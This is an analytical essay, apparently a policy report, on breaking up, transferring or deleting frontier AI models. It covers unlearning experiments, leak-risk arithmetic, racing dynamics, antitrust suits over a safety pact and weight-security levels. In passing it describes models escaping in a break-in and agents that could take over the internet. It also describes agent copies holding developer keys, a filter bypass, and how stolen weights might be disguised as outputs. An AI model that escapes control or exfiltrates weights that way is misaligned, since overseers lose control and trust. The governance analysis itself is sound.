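The US government briefly tried to impose a small part of this separation. In November 2024 the Justice Department's first proposed remedy in the search case would have made Google sell its stakes in competing AI companies. Brennan (2025), in *Felled by the Deregulatory Headwinds*, put Google's investments in Anthropic at $3 billion. She argued that profits from the search monopoly had paid for such investments, so keeping the shares would let Google continue to benefit from its illegal conduct. Anthropic told the court that losing Google as an investor would help OpenAI and Microsoft.

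In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked only that Google notify it of future AI investments. It said a forced sale might have unintended consequences in a fast-changing industry. Brennan, of AI Now, thought the change reflected the Trump administration's wish to speed up AI development.

Even a completed sale would have left Anthropic dependent on Google's computers. A frontier developer needs more chips than it can buy quickly, and a cloud company needs large customers to pay for its data centres, so long contracts would still tie the two together. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, considers these partnerships an efficient division of labour, in which the cloud company provides money and computing power and the developer builds the model. This is a good argument for letting them trade with each other, but a weaker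 one for letting the cloud company own part of the developer. A small developer might, however, struggle to raise the money elsewhere.

Separating cloud companies from AI developers would mainly reduce concentrated power, because a cloud company could no longer favour its own model or use its shares to influence a competitor. It would do little about misuse, theft or loss of control, since the same model would keep running on the same machines. A cloud company with no shares in a developer might be quicker to cut off a dangerous model, but it would still lose business from one of its largest customers.

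### Dividing a developer by product

A court could instead give the chatbot to one successor, the coding agent to another, and the business of supplying models to other software companies to a third. All three would need the same model weights, whereas AT&T's seven regional companies each received different telephone lines.

Developers usually train one large base model and then adapt it to each product, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, with further training, instructions and software. The coding agent needs the base model's English to understand a request, and the chatbot needs its programming ability to analyse a spreadsheet. Training spreads these abilities across billions of weights. Some large models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their weights for each word, but the parts don't correspond to products. Removing the parts that the chatbot uses would probably ruin the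 coding agent.

Each successor would therefore need a full copy of the weights, the code to run them and enough chips. It would also have to train the next base model itself or buy one from somebody else, since the copy would soon be out of date. A court could avoid the extra copies by leaving the weights with one successor and making it sell the others access. Those companies would depend on a competitor, as Dish depended on T-Mobile, and somebody would have to supervise the price and quality.

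Dividing a developer by product could reduce concentrated power if the successor companies became independent in practice. But it would give thieves more targets, and a user banned from one company for misuse could try another.

### Training successors to forget

Solanki and Creager designed their breakup method to respect the wishes of the people whose data the parent company had collected. Each user decides which successor may have which kind of data, and each successor retrains the parent's model on only the data it is permitted to have. Catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones, is normally a problem, but Solanki and Creager used it to remove what the successor was not supposed to have.

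Their test with ten classes of image had favoured this method over training a new model. They also tried it on handwritten digits, with a hypothetical successor that kept three of the ten. After the extra training, the image generator failed on 95.5% of requests for the other seven digits and succeeded on 91.4% of requests for the three it kept. A new model trained from scratch did slightly better, failing on 96.2% and succeeding on 95.5%, so the successor gained nothing from the parent's weights in this simple case.

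The third test used 30,000 résumés from a freelancing website. The parent's model predicted applicants' skills, and the successor needed it for administrative staff but not for software developers. Solanki and Creager measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises wrong and missed labels and has a maximum of 1. On administrative résumés, the parent's model scored 0.90. The extra training raised this to 0.96, while a model trained from scratch reached 0.81. On developer résumés, the retrained model scored 0.08. They also tried training a model directly against the unwanted data, but it became unstable after a few rounds.

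The experiments used small models and simulated only one successor at a time. The scores also measure a model's behavior in normal use. A model can fail such a test and still retain traces of the old skill, which a little more training might restore. For a dangerous model, a court could at least make the parent carry out the training that weakens the old skill, under supervision, before handing anything over, so that no successor holds the original weights.

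Even then, some products need the dangerous ability. A coding agent has to recognise security flaws to fix them, and the bypass that led to the June 2026 order against Anthropic reportedly consisted of asking Fable to do that. A successor company could perhaps remove knowledge of biology from its models, but it couldn't sell a good coding agent that lacked knowledge of how software fails.

### Separating research from deployment

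A court could also split an AI developer into one company that trains models and another that sells them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* compares breakups by function to the Glass-Steagall Act, the 1933 American law that separated commercial banks from investment banks. The Act was meant to remove bad incentives from ordinary banking and protect the wider economy when investments failed. The equivalent aim in AI would be to keep the pressure to make sales from influencing decisions about training and testing.

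The research company would train and test each model, then offer it to the deployment company, which could refuse it. This would add a second check before release, and it could reduce misuse if the deployment company ran its own tests and was liable for harm its customers caused.

The two companies would still need each other. The deployment company would need new models and help with faults that only the researchers could repair. After the June 2026 order, Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable in less than three weeks. Two separate companies might have spent part of that time arguing about who should do the work and who should pay for it. The research company would need reports on how its models behaved in use and, above all, money. If it received a share of the sales, it would again profit from an early release. A fixed fee or public funding would weaken that incentive, but the payer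 would have to cover very large computing costs without knowing what the research would produce.

The separation would do much less to prevent loss of control, because a model can escape before anyone sells it, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. That work would stay in the research company, which would have no customers to notice a problem.

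### The risk of a leak

Dividing a developer by product, or separating research from deployment, would usually increase the number of organisations that hold the weights. If each holder had a 5% chance of a serious leak in any year (a figure invented for illustration), and leaks were independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 5% with one holder, about 14% with three and about 30% with seven. The general formula for *n* holders, each with a risk *p*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

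Only the chance of at least one leak matters here, because all the copies are the same and a thief needs only one.

| Assumption about each holder after the split | One holder before the split | Three holders | Seven holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk stays at 5%, all of it independent | 5% | 14% | 30% |
| Risk falls to 2%, all of it independent | 5% | 6% | 13% |
| Risk falls to 1%, all of it independent | 5% | 3% | 7% |
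| Risk stays at 5%, about half of it shared | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| Risk stays at 5%, all of it shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A split makes a leak less likely overall only if each successor becomes much more secure than the original company. With three successors, each would have to reduce its risk of a leak to below about 1.7% a year, and with seven, to below about 0.7%. One careless successor can also outweigh the others' improvements. If six of the seven cut their risk to 1% but the seventh's rose to 10%, the total would be about 15%.

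Risks are shared when a single event exposes every copy, such as a break-in at a cloud company that all the successors use. Each extra holder then adds less danger. Successors would probably rent computers from the same few providers, so this is fairly realistic. But each would also have its own staff, passwords and office network, and a new company would be setting these up in a hurry. Unless the breakup order includes a strict security requirement, the first and fourth rows seem more plausible than the second and third.

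### More competitors and less caution

A breakup also changes how companies behave towards each other. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

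The teams also differ in how much they mind losing to a competitor, a measure called enmity. A team with an enmity of zero doesn't care who wins as long as nothing goes wrong, while a team with an enmity of one considers a competitor's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose more safety than that, the second team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to shrink the lead. When skills are spread randomly between 0 and 1, the average lead is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams. At the maximum enmity of 1, this is also the chance of avoiding disaster, which falls from 33% with two teams to 25% with three and about 13% with seven.

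The result depends on the assumptions. If each team knows only its own skill and enmity is low, a third team can make the race slightly safer, because the best of three teams is likely to be more skilled and can take more precautions and still win. The model also assumes a single race with one winner, and it leaves out regulators, lawsuits and customers who leave after an accident. An extra competitor also matters less when there are already many. Going from seven teams to eight lowers the average lead only from 12.5% to 11%.

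Still, the model gives a strong reason not to divide a developer by product. The successors would start with identical weights and would know each other's abilities exactly. None would have a lead, and in the model a company with no lead can't take any safety precautions without falling behind.

There is some evidence that developers feel this pressure. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They know the industry well, but it is also easier for them to blame competitors than their own management. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the same danger and recommends that developers test models together, share information and pool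 resources.

### The case against concentration

Antimonopoly writers worry more about a few companies becoming unaccountable. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* warns that AI agents could concentrate both market and political power in a few companies. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* argues that a country does not have to choose between competition and safety.

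In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he does not trust the leading companies to restrain themselves. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside each developer with the same access as employees. Karpf objects that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the developer's staff earn will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, and thinks such monitoring works only if a government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

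This argument for outside enforcement is convincing, but it doesn't show that a breakup would help. Three successor companies that each chose and paid their own evaluators would all have the same problem.

Concentration also creates single points of failure. If most hospitals and banks depended on one model, a hidden flaw or a sudden shutdown could affect all of them at once. Legion LegalTech had this problem on a small scale in June 2026, when it lost access to the model its platform ran on. But successor companies that share a base model also share its flaws. A customer who wants an alternative without those flaws needs a model that another developer trained separately, and a court can't create one by copying weights.

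The case against concentration is therefore a much stronger argument for keeping cloud companies from owning developers than for splitting a developer by product. Forcing Google to sell its shares in Anthropic would not have created another copy of Claude or a new competitor.

### The pacing proposal and the antitrust lawsuit

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies suggested responding to the race differently, by slowing down together. In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei expressed worry about the acceleration of AI research and the Hugging Face break-in, and feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Besides the evaluators, he proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian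 states. Training would continue, but companies would take longer to make each model safe.

The plan raised a legal problem because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

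Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on 18 September. They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the agreement. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built the complaint from public statements and press reports, without leaked documents. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, the replies as acceptance, and his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. Using the waiver request this way seems a little unfair, since it punishes a company for asking. Publicly welcoming a proposal also falls short of agreeing to delay particular models. The plaintiffs' better evidence is a statement by OpenAI's policy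 chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though the three could lawfully have discussed many safety questions.

Good intentions may not protect the companies if a court finds an agreement between them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an American engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. An antitrust specialist who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) pointed out that this decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

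#### The government's response

The Trump administration opposed the antitrust exemption. The president rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out new competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

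Other parts of the plan did better in Washington. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies at an earlier stage of the year's defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The White House also published an accord on superintelligence that supported steps similar to embedded evaluators, as Amodei noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). In that November essay, he moved towards legislation that would require testing, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and regulate the pace of development.

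#### Alternatives to an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They instead propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides what they consider real leadership. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers can cooperate more under existing law than the debate over an exemption suggests.

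Most of the specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge their plan. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, suggests that Congress could copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

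Guidance would probably be enough for developers that want to exchange test results or warn each other about escaped agents. It would be a weak basis for an agreement to delay new models, because the agencies can change their position and a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers from suing. A law limiting the pace of development would be safer for the companies and would also bind those that refused to join the agreement.

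A breakup would make this problem worse. Even the plaintiffs accept that a developer can lawfully decide by itself to delay a dangerous model. If a court split the developer into three competitors, the same delay would require an agreement among them. The court could partly solve this by letting the successors coordinate on safety under its supervision as part of the breakup order, much as the AT&T decree let the local companies run a joint engineering organisation. But the order would cover only the successors, which would still be racing against every other developer.

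## Transferring a model to a new owner

A court that wants to avoid creating more competitors could order the developer to transfer one model to a new owner instead of breaking the company up. Competition authorities often require similar transfers by approving a merger only if the companies sell a business or some assets, and a few authorities have later studied how the buyers did. In these studies, a sale counts as a success if the buyer became a strong competitor, but a regulator worried about a dangerous model may prefer a buyer that hardly uses it.

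### How often forced sales succeed

The FTC (2017) examined 89 merger orders it issued from 2006 to 2012. For 50 of them, its staff interviewed buyers, competitors and customers and collected sales figures. They sent questionnaires to the buyers in another 15, which involved local businesses such as supermarkets and clinics. They judged the other 24, all in the drug industry, mostly from information the agency already had.

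An order in the main group succeeded if competition stayed at its earlier level or returned to it within two or three years. Every sale of an ongoing business succeeded. Sales of selected assets, such as a brand and some patents without the staff and factory behind them, succeeded about 70% of the time.

The law firm Hughes Hubbard pointed out in *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* that about a fifth of the orders in the main group had failed. The study also ended too early to include two embarrassing cases. In one, the supermarket chain Albertsons bought its competitor Safeway in 2015 and sold 146 stores to Haggen, which had previously run only 18 and went bankrupt within a year. Perlman (2021), in *FTC's Chopra Knocks Agency's Merger Remedies Study*, reported that departing FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra had urged his colleagues to consider withdrawing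 the study.

European results were less favourable. The European Commission's *Merger Remedies Study* (2005) covered 96 remedies, 83 of them structural, in 40 cases. According to *Merger Control*, a news report on the study, 57% of the remedies clearly achieved their aim, 24% were partly effective and 7% were ineffective. The European Commission (2005) concluded that authorities needed to take more care over what is sold, how the seller looks after the business before the sale, who buys it and who monitors the process.

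John Kwoka, the economist who also wrote about the AT&T breakup, is more critical. He pooled studies of completed mergers and concluded that American agencies accept remedies that don't protect competition. FTC economist Vita (2018) quotes Kwoka's finding that prices rose by 7.05% after mergers with divestitures. Fully effective divestitures would have kept the mergers from raising prices. Vita and a colleague, Osinski, objected to the size and make-up of Kwoka's sample, according to the abstract of *Kwoka’s Mergers, Merger Control, and Remedies* (2018).

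Both assessments have limits, since the FTC was evaluating its own work and Kwoka had only a small number of mergers to study. But Kwoka also found that conduct remedies did substantially worse than divestitures, and his criticism does not undermine the FTC's finding that divesting whole businesses works better than divesting selected assets.

When a dangerous model is sold, a more complete package is more likely to give the buyer a working business but changes less about how the model is run. A buyer that received only the weights would have to find the staff, chips and monitoring itself. If the whole developer were sold, the same people would run the same model on the same machines for different shareholders.

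### The usual safeguards

Authorities have developed several safeguards against failed sales. One is to require an upfront buyer, meaning a buyer that the authority approves before the merger closes. A 1999 FTC study found that only about three quarters of the agency's divestitures succeeded. The FTC (2017) explained that it then required upfront buyers more often, partly to make sure that somebody wanted the assets, especially when they did not amount to an ongoing business.

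A hold-separate order requires the seller to keep the business apart from its other operations until the sale, and usually to keep funding it adequately. Transitional services are help the seller provides after the sale, such as running the buyer's computer systems for a year. A monitoring trustee checks that the seller meets these obligations. If the seller misses the deadline for the sale, a divestiture trustee can take over the sale and accept whatever price is reasonably available.

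These safeguards would need changes to work for a model. A regulator can easily insist on an upfront buyer in a merger because the companies want to close their deal and can't until they find one. A developer that already owns a dangerous model has no deal to close, so the regulator would first have to suspend the model to make the developer lose money by delaying.

Buyers also expect to inspect what they are buying. Several bidders might want to test the model, including its most dangerous abilities, and losing bidders would keep what they learned. The trustee could restrict testing to the seller's machines and limit the number of questions to make distillation harder.

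A hold-separate order would have to forbid copying the weights or using the model's outputs to train another model. The new holder would probably need the developer's engineers to fix faults for months as a transitional service, but engineers often need access to the weights to repair a model, and the order is meant to take that access away.

### HPE and Juniper

The closest software case is Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper Networks. Both companies sold wireless networks to large organisations, and only Cisco sold more of them in the United States. Juniper had grown quickly with software from Mist, a start-up it bought in 2019. Part of this software, AI Ops, monitors a customer's network and diagnoses connection failures. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop the $14 billion deal.

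According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), the department's antitrust lawyers then told HPE that a software licence would be "completely inadequate". They wanted HPE to sell Juniper's office networking business, including the Mist source code, and then negotiate with the new owner if it still needed the code. HPE answered that such a broad sale was not feasible for technical, operational and financial reasons. It went to more senior officials, with help from lobbyists who had connections in the administration. Intelligence officials, including the CIA director, also expressed support for the company.

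Senior Justice Department officials settled the case against HPE's acquisition of Juniper in June 2025, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a wireless business with about 0.1% of the market that was aimed mainly at smaller firms, and to auction a licence for the AI Ops source code. The department later dismissed two antitrust officials who had objected, citing insubordination.

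The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Proposed Final Judgment* is a useful model for the practical details of a software transfer. It requires Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) to grant a perpetual, worldwide software licence that HPE can revoke only for malfeasance. HPE must offer the licensee a year of updates, repairs and help with installation, which can be extended by six months. It must also help up to 30 engineers and 25 salespeople move to the licensee, pay them incentives to go, and not try to recruit them back for a year. If the code depends on another company's software and the transfer needs that company's consent, HPE only has to help with the negotiations.

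A group of states opposed the settlement in court. They argued that the licence was worth less because it was not exclusive, and that HPE should have sold the code and licensed it back. The two sides also disagreed about how much past data the software required. The states' expert thought it required 12 to 24 months of data, which the licence did not include, but the judge accepted the view of HPE's chief AI officer that one to four weeks was enough. As in the Google cases, the person who knew the software best worked for the seller.

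Judge Casey Pitts approved the settlement on 12 August 2026, and MLex's *HPE-Juniper judge enters final judgment approving settlement with US DOJ* (2026) reported the final judgment the next day. Pitts thought a broader sale would probably have protected competition better, but he could only accept or reject what the parties had agreed. If he had rejected it, the Justice Department might have lost at trial or dropped the case, and HPE would then have kept everything. More than a year after the settlement, he was still writing about an "eventual licensee". In the meantime, he had refused to order HPE to stop merging its operations with Juniper's.

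The settlement would be a poor precedent for removing a dangerous model from its developer. HPE retains full ownership of the software and will continue to develop it, according to CRN's *The HPE-Juniper Networks U.S. DOJ Settlement*. The judgment also provides for a second licensee if more than one bid exceeds $8 million. That makes sense if the aim is competition, but with a dangerous model it would give a third company the weights. The episode also suggests that a developer with friends in the security services might get its preferred terms from the government before a judge saw the case.

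### The asset package for a frontier model

The HPE judgment takes a few pages to list what the company must hand over. An order to transfer a frontier model would need a longer list.

| Item | What the order should cover | Can a court transfer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every saved version, including those from before safety training | Yes |
| Training and serving code | Source code, settings and records of how the developer trained the model | Yes, except for other companies' software |
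| Training data | Copies, and records of where the data came from | In part, because of licences and privacy law |
| Filters and monitoring | The software, and the weights of any smaller models that do the filtering | Yes |
| Safety records | Test results, past incidents, known ways around the filters and banned accounts | Mostly; privacy law may limit user records |
| Patents and trade secrets | A sale with no licence back to the seller | Yes |
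| Customer contracts | Transfer to the buyer, with notice to customers | Often, though some customers may have to agree |
| Computing contracts | The seller's help in getting the provider's consent | **No**, unless the contract or the provider allows it |
| Partners' licence rights | A list of every licence and every copy | **No**; they normally stay with the partner |
| Staff knowledge | Job offers, incentives to move and written instructions | **No** |

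The safety records would matter more here than in an ordinary sale. A buyer that received the weights without them would have to rediscover each weakness, perhaps only after criminals had exploited it. The records are also dangerous, because they list known ways around the filters, which an attacker could use. They need the same protection as the weights, and losing bidders should not see them.

Partners' rights to use a model could defeat the transfer. The buyer of a patent or a piece of software generally has to respect licences the seller has already granted. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced an agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models to 2032. If a court ordered OpenAI to transfer a model without making Microsoft a party to the case, Microsoft could probably keep using the model. Each partner the court brought into the case could raise its own objections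 and perhaps claim compensation.

HPE had to help up to 30 engineers move with a single piece of networking software, so a frontier model might require hundreds. The safety team may be the hardest to move, because its members could disapprove of the new owner or prefer to work on the developer's next model.

### Moving the file

Moving the weights is easy. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. A fast data centre connection carries 100 billion bits a second, so the transfer takes:

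16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds

A 2-terabyte model file would take about four and a half hours to transfer at 1 gigabit a second, a speed some homes have. Developers can also shrink the file to 500 gigabytes by storing each weight in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. A connection of 100 gigabits a second would then transfer it in 40 seconds.

Running one copy also takes little hardware by the industry's standards. Eleven chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can hold the full 2 terabytes, though in practice the holder would use two servers with eight chips each to leave room for the calculations. Serving millions of customers takes far more hardware, but a receiver or a small public laboratory could rent enough to test the model.

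Because copying is so quick, developers try to slow it down. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. A limit of about half a megabit a second would stretch the theft of a 2-terabyte file over a year, but a popular model sends out more than that in ordinary answers. If it produced a million words or parts of words a second, at four bytes each, its answers would total 2 terabytes in less than six days, so a thief who could disguise the weights as answers might need about a week.

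An official transfer would require the developer to lift such limits or carry the weights out on an encrypted drive. Either method would briefly suspend normal security. The court could avoid this by leaving the weights where they are and transferring the cloud account and encryption keys to the new owner. The cloud company would still have the weights on its machines, but nobody would have to make another copy.

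The hard part is still making sure the seller keeps no backups, no test copies on researchers' machines, and no smaller models distilled from the one it sold.

### How secure the new holder would have to be

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, describes 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of protection, each meant to keep out a more capable attacker than the one below it.

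| Level | Attackers it should keep out |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take an easy opportunity |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged that no developer could reach the fifth level without years of work and help from national security agencies. Since 2025 a group of specialists called the SL5 Task Force has been working out what that level would require. Anthropic designed its May 2025 measures to stop most criminal groups, but not the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

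Before any transfer, a court should ask for an assessment of whether the new holder meets the security level the model requires. Security depends on the holder's buildings, networks and staff, so it does not transfer with the model. A model that was reasonably safe from criminals at a large developer could become an easy target at a company that has just opened its first office. A transfer to protect the weights makes sense only if the new holder is already more secure than the developer, and few organisations are likely to qualify.

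### Who could hold the model

The HPE judgment requires the buyer and the licensee to have the "intent and capability" to compete. A court worried about danger would also need a capable holder, but in some cases one that does not intend to compete. Four kinds of holder seem possible.

| Holder | Can it run the model? | Can it secure the weights? | Would it resist using them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival developer | Yes, perhaps after adapting the code to its chips | About as well as its own models | Probably not |
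| A new company | Only after it raises money and rents chips | Not at first | No, if it depends on sales |
| A court-appointed receiver | Yes, with hired staff | Only with specialist help | For a while, if the court's order is clear |
| A public body | A few could | A few could, perhaps better than a company | It depends on the agency's job |

A rival developer is the most capable buyer but a ​poor choice if the danger is concentrated power, the case in which it is least suitable. It would get a competitor's best model and could train its next model on that model's outputs, even if the order barred it from selling the original. A rival makes more sense if the seller has been careless and the rival has a clearly better record, but a court would struggle to verify that record while all the leading developers keep their strongest models private.

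A new company would avoid that concentration of power, but it would face difficulties like those of Dish, which had to build a mobile network while depending on a competitor. The new company would also have to pay for chips from the first day, so it would be under pressure to sell access quickly and to as many customers as possible. A charity or trust with guaranteed funding could wait, but someone would have to provide the money and choose the trustees.

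A receiver is a person a court appoints to take control of property during a dispute or bankruptcy. American courts regularly use receivers against fraudulent businesses. At the FTC's request, a judge can appoint one without warning the owner, and the receiver then takes over the offices, changes the passwords and secures the records. This speed would be useful for a model that the owner could copy in minutes.

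But a receiver normally has to preserve the property's value for its owners and creditors, and an unused model loses value every month. The court would have to order the receiver to put safety first and specify whether it may run the model at all. The receiver would also rely heavily on the developer's own engineers, who might be the only people able to find every copy. Receivership therefore looks suitable for a few weeks or months while a court decides what to do, but much less so as a permanent arrangement.

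Some public bodies could run a frontier model. The US Energy Department's national laboratories have large computers, staff with security clearances, and decades of experience in guarding nuclear weapons research. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A laboratory would also not need to earn money from the model.

Governments have their own reasons to use dangerous models, and they also lose secrets. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it for its own spying instead of reporting it. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. A model that can find such flaws would tempt the same kind of agency. If a government takes custody of one, it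 should place the model with a body that does no military or intelligence work, and outside inspectors should be able to see every use. Few public bodies have that much independence and can also keep a model secure.

### Planning a transfer in advance

Banking offers a better model for a quick transfer than competition law. On Friday 10 March 2023, California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, as receiver. By Monday the FDIC had moved the deposits to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controlled. Two weeks later it agreed to sell most of the business to another bank, First Citizens. The FDIC could do this because it already had the power by statute and had closed hundreds of banks.

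Since the financial crisis of 2008, the largest American banks have also had to write "living wills", plans for winding them up quickly without public money. If a bank does not correct an inadequate plan, regulators can limit its growth and eventually order it to sell parts of its business. They restricted Wells Fargo's expansion for this reason in December 2016.

A living will for a frontier developer could list every copy of the weights, everyone with access to them, and the people and software a new holder would need. It could also name an approved holder, which would prepare secure machines in advance. The developer and the holder could rehearse the handover with a harmless file of the same size.

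The plan would mainly help with the items that a court can't transfer immediately. A developer could put a clause in each computing contract that lets a new holder take over after a government order. Its licences could say that, after such an order, a partner loses its rights and must erase its copy. Staff could agree in their employment contracts to help for six months in exchange for a bonus. A regulator would have to require these terms of all large developers, because a cloud company would be reluctant to accept them from only one customer.

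Bank plans have not always worked. Switzerland had a detailed plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was failing in March 2023, the authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead because they feared that the plan would set off a wider panic. An AI regulator might also abandon its plan under pressure and give the model to whichever large competitor could take it immediately. Deciding to act would also be harder, because experts may disagree for weeks about whether a model is dangerous, whereas a bank that can't pay its depositors has plainly failed. The regulator would also have to check whether the old owner had kept a copy of the model. This problem doesn't arise with deposits, which are useful only to the bank that owes them.

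Even so, a list of copies and a prepared holder would help with nearly any order, including a temporary halt. Both would cost little compared with what developers spend on computing. A complete list of copies would also help anyone trying to steal the model, so the regulator should probably inspect the list at the developer's offices rather than keep its own.

### Public ownership of developers

A government could also buy the developer or build AI systems itself. Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, has argued for systems that the government builds and runs, so that it depends less on contractors. This would increase the government's AI capacity and might one day produce a suitable holder for other developers' models, but it would not take a dangerous model away from anyone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government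 would eventually run the most advanced AI work as a national project, much as it ran the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb.

A full takeover solves some of the problems with the asset package. The staff, the contracts and the safety team come with the company, and nobody has to move the weights. It also transfers an ongoing business, the kind of divestiture that did best in the FTC's study. But the government would have to pay for the whole company, which would cost far more than compensation for a single model. Researchers could still resign. The takeover would also give one government both the model and the means to build its successors, which is the worst result for anyone whose main concern is concentrated power.

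Partial ownership is simpler than a transfer because the government would not need to copy the weights or find engineers to run the model. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel. It also received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a single share that gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing certain plants. A golden share in an AI developer could carry a veto over the release of a model or the sale of its weights. But the developer would still have the model, and officials would have to notice a bad decision before they could veto it, so this would work much like a conduct remedy.

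### Dangers that follow the model

The risk of theft rises during the handover, even if the new owner is more secure. Both organisations have the weights, people on each side have temporary access, and foreign intelligence services can learn the timing of the transfer from the public court case.

The risk of misuse also transfers with the model. Even a new owner that vets its customers strictly would need the previous owner's list of banned users to stop those users from opening new accounts. A new owner that depends on revenue from customers has less reason to be strict, so the choice of owner affects misuse more than the terms of the sale do.

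Transferring a model moves concentrated power to the new owner, and the government that chooses the owner gains influence over that owner. HPE's experience suggests that companies would lobby hard over the choice.

A transfer may make loss of control more likely, because the model keeps its tendencies and the new holder does not know them. The developer's staff may have learned to recognise the warning signs, while the new team would start with written records and no experience of running the model. Copies working as agents inside the developer's systems might also have access to the accounts and keys that the trustee is trying to transfer, so the developer should shut down these copies before the handover begins.

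## Deleting a model and checking that it is gone

A regulator that can't find a holder it trusts could order the developer to delete the model instead. The FTC has ordered companies to delete models since 2019, though these were mostly small models built with personal data. It has relied mainly on the companies' own written statements that the models were gone. A frontier developer would have much more to gain from keeping a copy, and one surviving copy would defeat the order.

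### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC issued the first order, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC*, in November 2019. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected Facebook users' data through an app. The order covered the data and anything derived even partly from it, "including any algorithms or equations". It took effect sixty days after the FTC served it. The company then had ten days to delete everything and thirty to confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to name everyone with whom it had shared the data. The company had already filed for bankruptcy and, according to the FTC, never answered the complaint, so nobody argued against the remedy.

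The photo storage app company Everalbum had trained facial recognition software on its users' pictures. The FTC's 2021 settlement, *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc*, gave the company ninety days to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data. Everalbum could keep material that a court or agency needed as evidence, but had to describe what it kept and why. The FTC could demand further sworn reports, interview willing staff and pose as a customer, but the order did not require anyone to examine the company's storage. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the settlement "an important course correction", according to the law firm Weil, because an earlier settlement had let Google and YouTube keep algorithms trained on disputed data.

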